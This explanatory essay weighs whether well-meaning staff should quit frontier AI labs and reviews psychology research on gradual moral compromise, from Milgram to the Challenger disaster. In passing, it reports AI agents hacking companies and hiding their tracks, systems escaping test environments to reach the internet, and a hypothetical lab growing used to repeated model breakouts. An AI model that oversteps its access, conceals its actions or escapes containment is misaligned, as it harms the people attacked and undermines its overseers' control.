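# Should well-meaning AI workers leave frontier labs? How gradual moral compromise happens and how to decide

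## The argument for leaving, and the choices a worker has

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most prominent, and Meta and xAI compete with them. Many of their employees took the job because they thought the technology was dangerous and wanted careful people involved. They had some reason for hope, since many of the companies began as idealistic research labs that valued scientific openness, as Curi recounts in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). The labs have since become large businesses racing one another, and some employees now believe they are helping to build something that could do catastrophic harm. Lab staff, career advisers and campaigners disagree about whether these employees should resign.

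### The jobs inside a frontier lab

Capabilities work makes models more powerful. It includes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text, and the design of better architectures, data and training methods. Safety work aims to make models behave as intended, or to limit the harm they can do. Some safety researchers study alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers want), others try to understand what goes on inside a model, and security engineers guard the trained model against theft. Policy staff write the company's rules for releasing its systems and lobby governments. Product, sales, marketing, recruitment and operations staff turn the research into a business.

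The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours publishes the most detailed public guide to these jobs, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024). The nonprofit says that the overwhelming majority of roles speed up progress toward very powerful AI, either through research or by making the company more successful. Recruiters and salespeople therefore contribute too, though indirectly.

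Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers use those ratings to train the model to give answers people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make models controllable, but it also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell, and it arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does.

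Capabilities jobs also differ in how much they accelerate AI development. The same guide rates building ever larger models as the strongest accelerant and tuning finished models as a weaker one. Since 2024, however, the labs have made large gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so researchers who tune finished models can take less comfort from that distinction.

### The alleged harms

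Loss of control is the gravest of them. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems. If this happens fast, people may no longer be able to understand or correct the resulting systems. Insiders share the fear, and some have publicly estimated how likely it is. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that development could outrun human understanding and control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing it. Smaller failures of this kind have already happened, though none was a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into companies over the summer of 2026 and tried to cover their tracks, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to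 safety* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described systems that broke out of their test environments and reached the internet without permission.

A worker can add to this danger by helping a lab that may build the system that goes wrong, or whose progress may leave everyone less time to prepare, partly by spurring rivals. It is debatable, however, whether faster progress increases the danger. 80,000 Hours describes a possible "hardware overhang", in which researchers hold back now while computing power keeps growing, so that later progress could come in a more sudden and dangerous burst.

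Military use is a separate complaint. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* discusses the automation of warfare, and Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026. Another complaint is manipulation, since people confide in chatbots and a company that earns money from their attention has both the means and a motive to steer them. Zoë Hitzig, one of the researchers in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), left OpenAI over its move into advertising, which she thought was a step toward such manipulation.

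People leave frontier labs for different reasons. The Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some feared loss of control, some opposed military contracts, and others thought that research on unemployment and social change would go better outside a company. What a worker should do depends on the concern. Someone who objects to a weapons contract may be able to move to a team that has nothing to do with it, but someone who thinks that the next model could escape human control will find very few roles at the lab that do not contribute to that model.

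Some workers doubt that the technology is catastrophically dangerous. 80,000 Hours named Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as a prominent sceptic. A worker who has looked at the evidence and agrees with him has no reason to leave over loss of control, though the complaints about weapons and manipulation might still apply.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument for leaving runs as follows.

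1. The worker joined with goodwill, meaning to make AI safer or more beneficial.
2. Since then the worker has learned more about the harm that the work may do.
3. The worker still contributes to that harm.
4. The worker cannot change the lab's course enough from inside.
5. So the worker should leave.

The claim about goodwill is psychological, and the conclusion does not need it, because a cynic who contributes to a catastrophe ought to stop too. But the claim raises the question of why a well-meaning person who has learned of serious harm has not left. One explanation is ethical drift, a gradual lowering of one's own standards through steps that each seem acceptable. Another is that the person has thought it through and has good reasons to stay.

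Learning about the harm depends on both the quality of the evidence and whether the worker faces it or explains it away. In 不懂经's reading, the eight interviewees had known about the risks from the start, and some had joined because of them. What changed was their trust in the companies and the people who ran them. Evidence that a company can't be trusted, such as broken commitments or the way managers treated a warning, is different from evidence that AI is dangerous.

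Whether a pretraining researcher still contributes is nearly a plain question of fact. The question is harder for a safety researcher, whose work both reduces risk and speeds up development, because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the two effects. Even when a worker clearly contributes, that doesn't settle how much blame they deserve. Philosophers discuss this as complicity, the moral responsibility for a wrong that one contributes to but that others mainly carry out.

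The claim that a worker cannot change enough from inside combines a forecast with a moral judgement about how much change is enough. A policy researcher who delays one bad release a year has changed something. If the company's direction stays the same, whether that is enough depends on how bad the direction is and what else the researcher could be doing.

Only the conclusion is openly moral, and it does not follow from the other four steps without a further principle. One candidate is that a person should do whatever leads to the best results, in which case the worker should leave only if leaving would have better results than staying. The other is that a person should not take part in a grave wrong, even if someone else would do the same work. 80,000 Hours appeals to something like the second principle when it writes of a "strong common-sense moral case" against doing harmful work that would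 get done anyway. A worker who accepts only the first principle needs to find out much more before resigning.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is a first-person account of most of these steps. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 believing in its founding premise, came to doubt that the company made the world better, and quit.

### How its advocates put it, and where they differ

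The bluntest version of the argument is *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. It asks every reader employed at Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Microsoft, Meta and similar companies to quit, whatever their job. The post spends little time on evidence and appeals to conscience instead, arguing that readers are clever enough to see through their employers' promises and will not forgive themselves if the technology kills people. The discussion below the post includes a template for a resignation email.

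One commenter on the post put the chance that AI kills everyone above 50% but still advised against quitting, because the replacement would be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger. The commenter thought it better to stay until many workers could press for a pause together. The author replied that the time for a pause was now, and suggested a strike or a union. Another commenter objected to telling people that they already agree and are lying to themselves. Believers and atheists have long said this about each other, and it often misjudges what the listener thinks. The objection is sound. Self-deception is common, but accusing someone of it requires more evidence than the fact that they disagree.

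Other, more careful opponents of all lab work argue that safety staff cannot separate their work from the companies' main product, which is more capable models. A lab will apply any alignment technique that makes a model more useful, and engineers who want a better product can turn a test for dangerous abilities into a target. Having a safety team also reassures outsiders that scaling can continue. These critics then answer the usual reasons for joining one at a time. For instance, some people hope to sound an alarm at the critical moment. The critics reply that junior staff will not see the critical information, that a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and that the evidence may look ambiguous to outsiders.

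A harsher version of the argument is that working at a lab corrupts people. On this view, a few worried employees could hope to shape the culture when labs were small, but since the success of ChatGPT the companies have shaped their employees instead, through money, prestige and friendship. Its proponents expect resignations to help even if they do not slow the labs, because former employees could speak freely and a movement for regulation would lose its awkward ties to the industry. They therefore think it is beside the point that someone else will take the job. Critics doubt that corruption is inevitable, and point out that having worked at a lab can make a person better informed and more credible in public.

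*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* applies the same objection to people who advertise lab jobs. Its author had complained to 80,000 Hours about listing jobs that helped labs scale commercially, including roles in IT support, prompt engineering and general software. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs and kept the others.

80,000 Hours objects to particular roles, and its recommendation on lab jobs in general is "it's complicated". It advises people to avoid capabilities and business jobs unless they have great trust in the company's leadership, but considers some safety, governance and security jobs among the most valuable anywhere. On its jobs board, it recommends only safety, policy and security posts at OpenAI.

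People who favor leaving and people who favor staying can agree on nearly every fact about what labs do today and still disagree about how likely safety research inside a lab is to work. Someone who puts that chance near zero sees a safety job as a cosmetic addition to a dangerous project. If the chance is even modest, a small improvement by one good researcher could be worth a great deal.

### What a worker can actually do

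A worker who has doubts can leave quietly or publicly, but can also stay as before, change teams, refuse certain tasks, object inside the company, or object in public while still employed. The standard terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who called leaving a failing organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice".

Staying at the lab without changing anything is also a choice, though it rarely feels like one. It is the right choice for someone who has examined their doubts and found them weak.

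Changing teams suits a worker who objects to their role more than to the company. But the worker can end up doing different work from what they wanted, even if no one intends it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that steered applicants for risk-reducing jobs toward other work during hiring, and it warns employees to watch for changes in their role.

Refusing tasks works best when the worker has set a red line, a condition chosen in advance that will lead them to refuse or resign. Without one, they may bargain with themselves again over each new request.

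Whether objecting from inside a lab works depends on who objects. Top researchers are so scarce that some command pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and Curi describes a small group of them challenging executives over policy. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company attributes the shift to what it sees in its own technology, so it is uncertain how much influence the employees had. Most workers have far less leverage. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations.

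Speaking publicly from inside has become more common, and *Pacing the Frontier* shows that more than a thousand people can do it together. Its signatories asked for something that several lab leaders also favoured, which lowered the risk. Sharper criticism may be riskier. In October 2026 OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who told NPR that the company had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Whichever account is right, employees who are thinking of speaking out have to consider that they could lose their jobs.

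A worker who leaves quietly stops contributing to the lab's work but tells the public nothing about it. Workers don't always choose this silence freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even mentioning that the agreements existed.

At least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, for varied reasons, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). How much others can learn from a departure depends on how much the person is willing to explain. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" but, as Entrepreneur noted, did not specify why he was leaving. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, urged researchers at AI labs, including former colleagues, to reconsider their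 own position, Fortune (2026) reported.

A worker can object from inside the lab first and resign later, but can seldom return to object after resigning.

### The order of the questions

A worker first has to ask whether their own judgement has slipped. Motivated reasoning, which means reasoning toward the conclusion one wants or needs to be true, would make every later answer unreliable. A person may have grown comfortable with the work because the evidence improved or simply because it was convenient to feel that way.

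The worker can next ask how responsible they would be, in this job, for any harm that happens, and then estimate what leaving would change. That depends partly on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work, and partly on selective exit, in which the most worried staff quit and the less worried remain in charge. The worker can fairly judge the case for staying only after these steps, because its strength depends on what this particular person could achieve inside the lab that nobody else would.

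Money, family, immigration status and vesting (the schedule on which promised company shares become an employee's own) are real constraints, but they come after the decision about what would be right. They mainly affect when and how a person can act, and a worker who starts with them may never reach the other questions. The last decision is how to leave: whether to give reasons, to whom, and with what evidence.

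## How good intentions give way in small steps: the psychological evidence

People often explain business scandals by saying that the culprits gradually slid into wrongdoing. This idea of ethical drift is appealing because hardly anyone sets out to do serious wrong, but it is hard to test. An experiment has to compare people who reach a bad act in small steps with people who face the same act all at once. Some of the most famous studies never made that comparison. One study did, but researchers who repeated it did not get the same result.

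### Small requests and larger ones

The simplest mechanism is commitment. Someone who has agreed to a small thing finds it harder to refuse a bigger one. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this on housewives in Palo Alto, California. A caller asked them a few questions about the soaps they used, then rang back three days later to ask whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house and listing every product in it. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed to the visit, compared with 22% of another 36 who had received no earlier call. Women in another group had said they would answer the questions but were never asked them. In that group 33% agreed to the visit, so doing the small favour seems to have mattered more than promising it.

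Their second experiment involved 112 residents. A researcher asked most of them for a small favour, such as displaying a card about safe driving or signing a petition to keep California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Among residents who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had taken the safe-driving card. Nearly half of those whose first favour had nothing to do with driving also agreed. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had done the first favour had begun to see themselves as the kind of person who helps with good causes.

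Later researchers have repeated this experiment in many forms and found a real but small average effect. Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Requests*, a textbook chapter, reports that the technique works especially well for charities and political causes, where signing something or giving a small gift seems to strengthen a person's support. According to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*, the technique tends to fail when people have an incentive to comply. The usual explanation is that people who are paid can attribute their behaviour to the money, so they have no reason to change how they see themselves.

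A safety researcher might spend an afternoon helping the product team reduce a model's needless refusals, give them a week the next month, and be on the launch team by the end of the year. She might now think of herself as someone who helps ship products. But she is also paid for this work, so the experiment is a doubtful guide to her case.

### Obedience, or belief in the project

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, is the most famous example of people moving step by step toward something terrible. He recruited 40 men, aged 20 to 50, for what he called a study of memory at Yale. Each man was told to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for each mistake, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped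 responding. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him more and more firmly to go on. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 went all the way to 450.

In Milgram's obedience experiment, each shock was only 15 volts stronger than the last, so a man who refused at 315 volts had to explain to himself why 300 had been acceptable. That is a plausible reason why so many participants kept going, but Milgram never asked anyone to start at 450 volts, so we can't tell from his experiment how much the gradual increase contributed. When Dominic Packer reanalysed eight later versions in 2008, he found that participants were most likely to quit at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. This suggests that a distinct event can give people an occasion to stop, even when each step is small.

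The basic finding has held up fairly well in replications, though these stop at lower voltages because ethics rules now forbid the full procedure. Jerry Burger ended his 2009 version at 150 volts. In his main condition, 70% of 40 participants were ready to continue past that point, against 82.5% in the comparable Milgram experiment. In Poland in 2017, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues found that 90% of 80 people went to the end of a shortened scale. However, archival work has weakened the original evidence by showing that many of Milgram's participants suspected the shocks were fake, and that those who believed they were real were more likely to stop.

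Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants kept giving shocks because they believed in the project, whereas Milgram thought they had handed over responsibility to an authority. On Haslam and Reicher's account, which they call engaged followership, participants identified with the experimenter and with scientific progress, and saw the shocks as an unpleasant contribution to something worthwhile. In 2014, they and Megan Birney tested the idea with a harmless substitute for the shocks, in which people had to pick insulting adjectives for increasingly likeable groups. Appeals to the value of the research kept people going longest, and ordering them to continue by saying they had no choice was least effective. Haslam and Reicher also found letters in Milgram's archive from participants who said they were glad to have served science.

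Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz doubt that this is the whole explanation. They studied recordings of interviews made just after the experiment, in which obedient participants mostly said they had thought the learner was not really being harmed and had trusted Yale not to let anything terrible happen.

The two readings differ on why an engineer at a frontier lab would agree when her manager asks her to cut a month of testing to two weeks. If Milgram was right, she agrees because the manager is in charge. If Haslam and Reicher are right, she agrees because she thinks a careful lab must keep up with its rivals, and she would refuse if she stopped believing the lab was careful. The eight former employees whose interviews 不懂经 summarised fit the second reading better, since they knew about the risks all along and left after losing trust in the people in charge.

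### Change too slow to notice

In explanations based on commitment and obedience, people can see what they are doing. But they may instead fail to notice their standards changing, much as someone may miss a slow change in a picture. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick call one version of this the induction mechanism: people judge each new act against the last one, so if the last one was acceptable, a slightly worse one seems acceptable too.

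In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested this on people who were supposed to catch others cheating. In the first of four studies, 76 participants, mostly students, looked at pictures of jars of pennies over 16 rounds and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the contents. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 fine if they had approved a bad estimate.

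The jars always held about $10. For half of the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

In a second study, with 74 people, Gino and Bazerman asked participants to make their own estimates after the approvals and paid them for accuracy. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The gradual increase had apparently changed what people saw, but not nearly enough for them to believe the $14 figure.

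Max Bazerman, one of the two researchers, no longer stands by the paper's claims. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Francesca Gino record who handled the data, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study and that it did not confirm the original results. He also wrote that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. The 52% and 24% figures are therefore no longer reliable. People may still overlook gradual ethical change, but the idea has lost its best-known experimental support.

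Better evidence for a slippery slope comes from Welsh and colleagues' study of people's own cheating, *The slippery slope* (2015). Participants solved problems for money over three rounds and reported their own scores. The researchers later identified anyone who had lied by matching hidden codes on the worksheets and answers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. For one group, the reward for cheating began small and grew. Half of this group cheated when a problem was worth 25 cents, and 60% cheated in the last round, when it was worth $2.50, according to the researchers' figures quoted in Big Think. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30% did.

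Over the three rounds, the share of cheaters in the gradual group rose only from 50% to 60%. Most of the cheaters were therefore willing to cheat from the start and continued as the stakes rose. This suggests that a small early lapse makes a large one easier to accept later, but it does not show that honest people gradually become dishonest. The researchers attribute the effect to excuses, which are easier to use again after the first time. Two of the researchers, speaking to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School, gave "No one got hurt" and "Everyone does it" as typical examples.

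The induction mechanism might affect a lab employee who reviews safety reports before each release. The first report omits a minor test for lack of time, and the next omits two. If she compares each report only with the one before, she may approve a fifth report that she would have sent back if it had come first.

### Feelings that fade

Wrongdoing usually feels bad at first, but the feeling may fade with repetition. In 2016 Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues looked for this effect in the brain. They showed 80 adults a large picture of a jar of pennies for three seconds and asked each to advise a partner on how much money it held. According to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the jars held between £15 and £35 and the partner was an actor. The researchers varied who gained if the volunteer exaggerated.

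Over 60 rounds, volunteers exaggerated more and more only when they stood to gain. When only the partner benefited, they lied at a steady rate, according to PBS NewsHour's *Telling a lie makes way for the brain to keep lying* (2016). Some of the self-serving lies reached £12 or more. *Brain study shows why lying becomes easier the more you do it* (Begley, 2016) reports that the team scanned the brains of 25 volunteers and found that the amygdala, a region that responds to emotion, reacted strongly to the first self-serving lie. The reaction then weakened, and the more it weakened, the bigger the next lie tended to be.

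The scanned group was small, and activity in the amygdala is at best an indirect sign of guilt. Volunteers may also have lied more because they learned that nothing happened to them when they did. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, however, dishonesty tended to decline over time, although the researchers had not set out to test this and the trend was only descriptive. They suggest the results differ because their participants earned money on every successful round, while Garrett's earned it on one round chosen at random.

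A communications employee might feel uneasy the first time she leaves an awkward test result out of a public statement, and feel nothing by the tenth time. Garrett's volunteers lied most when lying benefited both them and their partner. A lab employee is in a similar position if she thinks the company's success is good for the world and owns shares that rise with it.

### The standing of Gino's and Ariely's work

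Dan Ariely, a behavioural scientist at Duke University, was one of Garrett's three co-authors. Several of Ariely's and Gino's other papers have come under suspicion, so anyone describing dishonesty research has to check which findings depend on those papers.

In 2021 critics accused Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, of fabricating data in at least four studies, which she denies. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in her lawsuit. He stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked him to reconsider one claim, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider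 Ruling*).

The 2009 jar experiment is not among the disputed papers, which date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. The most detailed public evidence concerns the 2020 paper. In *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024) compared the file Harvard's investigators treated as the original with the one posted with the published study, and argued that someone had changed the values to produce the result. Gino replies that Harvard relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed. Another paper she wrote with Bazerman, on how irrelevant details affect judgements of unethical behaviour, failed a replication in 2025 (FORRT, *Nameless+harmless=blameless*).

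Gino and Ariely co-wrote a well-known 2012 paper with colleagues, which reported that people are more honest if they sign a pledge before filling in a form rather than after. In August 2021 critics published evidence of fraud in one of its three studies, and the journal retracted the paper the following month. In 2023 the same critics reported signs of fraud in a second study. Gino and Ariely both deny fabricating data.

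In September 2026, *Psychological Science* retracted Ariely's 2002 study of deadlines and procrastination, the second of his papers to be retracted. After other researchers failed to replicate one of the study's experiments, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026) reported evidence of fraud in the original data. The journal retracted the study within days, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely said that neither the surviving records nor his memory can explain the anomalies (Ynet, *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*, 2026).

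These cases do not discredit all related research. Garrett and Sharot's experiment came from Sharot's laboratory at University College London, and the challenges to Ariely concern other work. Neither Ariely nor Gino co-wrote the cheating study by Welsh and colleagues. Reviews of the field need more care, because they mix sound and doubtful findings and Gino co-wrote some of them, including Moore and Gino (2013), on how people neglect or justify wrongdoing.

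### The case for a single leap

*The road to bribery and corruption* (Köbis, Van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct challenge to the slippery slope. Students played a bidding game in which a player could bribe a public official to gain an unfair advantage. Jacobs describes the first of the paper's four experiments, with 86 students, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. Some students could offer the official a private holiday only after treating the official to a banquet, while others could offer the holiday straight away. In a similar game in an earlier paper, *Who Doesn't?*, the holiday gave the briber an advantage in every round of bidding.

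Across all four experiments, people were more likely to choose severe corruption when it was available at once than when they had first engaged in a minor form. If people slide into corruption, offering the banquet should instead have made the holiday easier to offer. The researchers kept the payoffs constant, so the chance of more money does not explain the result, and neither do differences in how people judged the acts.

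Köbis and colleagues suggest that a person can see a large bribe as a rare chance to take once and then put behind them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. Someone who works up to one in stages has to act corruptly more than once, which makes it harder to keep feeling like a decent person.

Other research also gives reason to doubt that dishonesty grows steadily. Daniel Effron and colleagues found that people given several chances to cheat tend to wait until the last one. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists this pattern alongside the slippery slope in its review of earlier work.

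Welsh and Köbis may both be right, because their gradual conditions differed. Welsh's participants repeated the same small act while the reward grew, so each round looked much like the last. In Köbis's bribery game, a banquet and a holiday were plainly different, and a player had to make a new decision about whether to go further. Gradual steps may therefore be most dangerous when they are hard to tell apart. When each step requires a visible decision, it may help people stop, as the 150-volt point did for some of Milgram's participants. Nobody has tested this explanation properly, and until someone does, we can't safely say that small steps generally lead to serious wrongdoing.

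Accepting a job at a lab is the closest equivalent to the leap. A researcher who had sworn off capabilities work might refuse several small compromises and then accept one extraordinary offer.

### Excuses, and questions that never come up

Whether people compromise gradually or all at once, most want to keep thinking well of themselves. Albert Bandura called the ways they manage this moral disengagement. In his theory, the prospect of guilt normally keeps people from harmful acts, but they can selectively switch off this restraint by redescribing the act, their part in it, its effects or its victims. He distinguished eight mechanisms, each of which is easy to imagine at a frontier lab.

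| Mechanism | What a lab worker might think |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | We need the stronger model in order to do good safety research. |
| Euphemistic labelling | We did not skip the test, we reduced its scope. |
| Advantageous comparison | Our rivals test far less than we do. |
| Displacement of responsibility | The chief executive decided to release it. |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Hundreds of people built this, and my part was tiny. |
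| Distortion of consequences | Nobody has shown that the model hurt anyone. |
| Dehumanisation | The people affected are numbers on a usage chart. |
| Attribution of blame | If criminals misuse it, that is their fault. |

Bandura and two colleagues tested part of the theory in 1975. Students gave what they believed were electric shocks to groups who had made poor decisions. They chose stronger shocks after overhearing someone describe the group as animals, and when they shared responsibility with others. Workplace evidence comes mostly from questionnaires. Employees who readily agree with excuses of this kind also tend to behave worse, but this does not show whether the excuses cause the behaviour or follow it.

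Every statement in the table could also be true. A rival may really test less, and some safety research may require a stronger model. Bandura's list describes how a reason can keep someone comfortable, but it can't be used to tell whether the reason is a good one. If a lab employee compares her company with a worse one, calling the comparison "moral disengagement" doesn't refute it.

People can also act wrongly without noticing that they have anything to excuse. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) described this as ethical fading, in which a person stops seeing the moral side of a decision and sees only a business, legal or engineering problem. Bland language, repetition and self-interest all contribute. The blog Mockingbird (2011) describes the related idea of "motivated blindness", the tendency to overlook information that works against one's own interest, and applies it to the auditors and credit-rating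 agencies that had damning data before the financial crisis and failed to report it.

Tenbrunsel and Messick published the best-known experiment behind ethical fading in 1999. Participants played factory managers deciding whether to keep an agreement to limit pollution. Those who faced weak inspections and small fines kept the agreement less than those who faced no fines. They tended to treat the choice as a business decision about whether breaking the agreement would pay, while more of the participants without fines saw it as an ethical choice.

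A release meeting at a lab could go the same way. If the company's safety policy requires extra safeguards for models above a certain test score, staff may debate whether a model's score is above the threshold and never ask whether the model is safe to release. The policy may still be worth having. Tenbrunsel and Messick got their result with weak penalties in a simulated factory, and a threshold with serious consequences might instead focus attention on safety.

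### How organisations make wrongdoing normal

The mechanisms so far work within one person, but a new employee usually joins a workplace where others already accept certain practices. Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand described in 2003 how organisations come to treat corruption as ordinary. Wrongdoing becomes institutionalised when a one-off decision turns into a routine that people carry out without thinking. Employees share rationalisations for it, many of them similar to those Bandura described. The organisation also socialises newcomers, who learn the practice from colleagues they like and admire. These three processes reinforce one another, so corruption can outlast the people who began it.

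Newcomers can be drawn into wrongdoing in several ways. Some are rewarded for changing their attitudes. Others are given a series of tasks, each slightly worse than the last, and some end up doing wrong while trying to resolve a real dilemma, such as a conflict between a deadline and a rule. For instance, a lab might let one team release a model before an outside review because of an emergency. The team saves the waiver form, other teams copy it, and a year later a new hire finds it in her training materials. She has not lowered her standards, because she never knew that outside review used to come first.

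Ashforth and Anand's account draws on case studies of corruption and earlier theory. They did not test it with an experiment, and Gino and Bazerman remarked that work of this kind gave no empirical evidence that the processes exist. The account also deals with plainly corrupt acts, and few people would describe ordinary lab work that way.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, a case that involved no corruption. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In the cold, the rubber seals (O-rings) in a booster rocket joint had failed to close the gap, and hot gas escaped through it. After years of work on the documents and interviews, Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that staff at NASA, the US space agency, had largely followed the rules. She found this more disturbing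 than what many people had concluded, which was that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

Engineers had designed the joint on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the O-rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that the seal could survive much worse, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When damage reappeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis. By 1985 they were finding damage on most flights. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal through a series of decisions that each look reasonable and properly documented.

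The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, Thiokol's managers conferred in private, and the company reversed its advice. Vaughan's theory explains well why the engineers struggled to make their case, since they and their managers had spent years declaring the joint safe enough to fly. It explains less of the reversal, in which pressure from NASA, Thiokol's customer, and the rank of the people involved seem to have mattered a great deal. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, put more blame on management, which estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 when working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

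Vaughan also began from a disaster and worked backwards. Engineers routinely accept anomalies, usually with good reason, and someone who studies only the disasters can't say how often accepting them ends badly. Still, investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident, which killed another seven astronauts, found the same pattern in how NASA treated falling insulating foam.

An equivalent at a frontier lab is easy to imagine. A model breaks out of its test environment and does no damage. The safety team investigates, fixes the particular fault and records the event as a known issue. The next model breaks out twice, again harmlessly, and the team notes that the rate is within the range it has seen before. Everyone has followed procedure, but the lab now releases models that its staff would have refused to release two years earlier.

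### What carries over to a frontier lab

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew which act was wrong, and the participants could easily have worked it out, as when the jar held $10 and the estimate was $14. Frontier lab staff have no comparable way to check, because informed people disagree about whether their work is harmful at all. A researcher who once opposed releasing powerful models and now supports it may have gradually lowered her standards, or she may have learned that earlier releases did less damage than she had feared, and these experiments give us no way to tell which.

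The experiments also took place in settings very unlike an AI lab. Participants were mostly students or strangers who spent about an hour on a task they did not care about, for a few dollars. Lab employees spend years on skilled work that many of them consider the most important in the world, among colleagues who are often their friends, and some become rich from it. Larger rewards and stronger loyalties could make motivated reasoning worse, but lab employees also have more knowledge and far more time to think.

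Vaughan's account probably applies best to AI labs. The NASA engineers she studied were skilled people working for a public mission, under schedule pressure, with a technology that nobody fully understood. They went wrong through the kind of technical judgements that safety staff make before every release. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because NASA's engineers had a written design standard to depart from, while many AI safety standards are only a few years old. A lab that revises one may be correcting a bad first guess.

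Engaged followership also fits AI labs well, which is uncomfortable for people who joined one out of concern about AI. In Haslam and Reicher's account, people do things they would otherwise refuse because they sincerely believe in a good cause. A sense of mission therefore doesn't protect against ethical drift, and may be how it happens. Hollander and Turowetz's finding has a parallel in labs too, since a junior employee may assume that an institution with so many clever and worried people would not let a disaster happen.

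The excuses Bandura describes apply to frontier labs with little change, because large companies divide work into small pieces and these labs have rivals to compare themselves with. Ethical fading fits less well. Some labs talk about catastrophe constantly, so the moral question does not disappear as Tenbrunsel and Messick describe. People might instead get used to the question and feel it less, but that is a guess that none of these experiments tested.

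The evidence on small requests and on blunted emotion gives much less reason to suspect a lab worker. The first effect is small and tends to disappear when people have an incentive to comply. The second comes from studies of volunteers who lied for money, and a pretraining researcher who believes in her work isn't lying to anyone. Köbis's bribery game is just as remote from lab work, but it does give a reason not to look only for gradual compromise. A worker who finds no series of small compromises since she joined may still have made one large one by taking the job.

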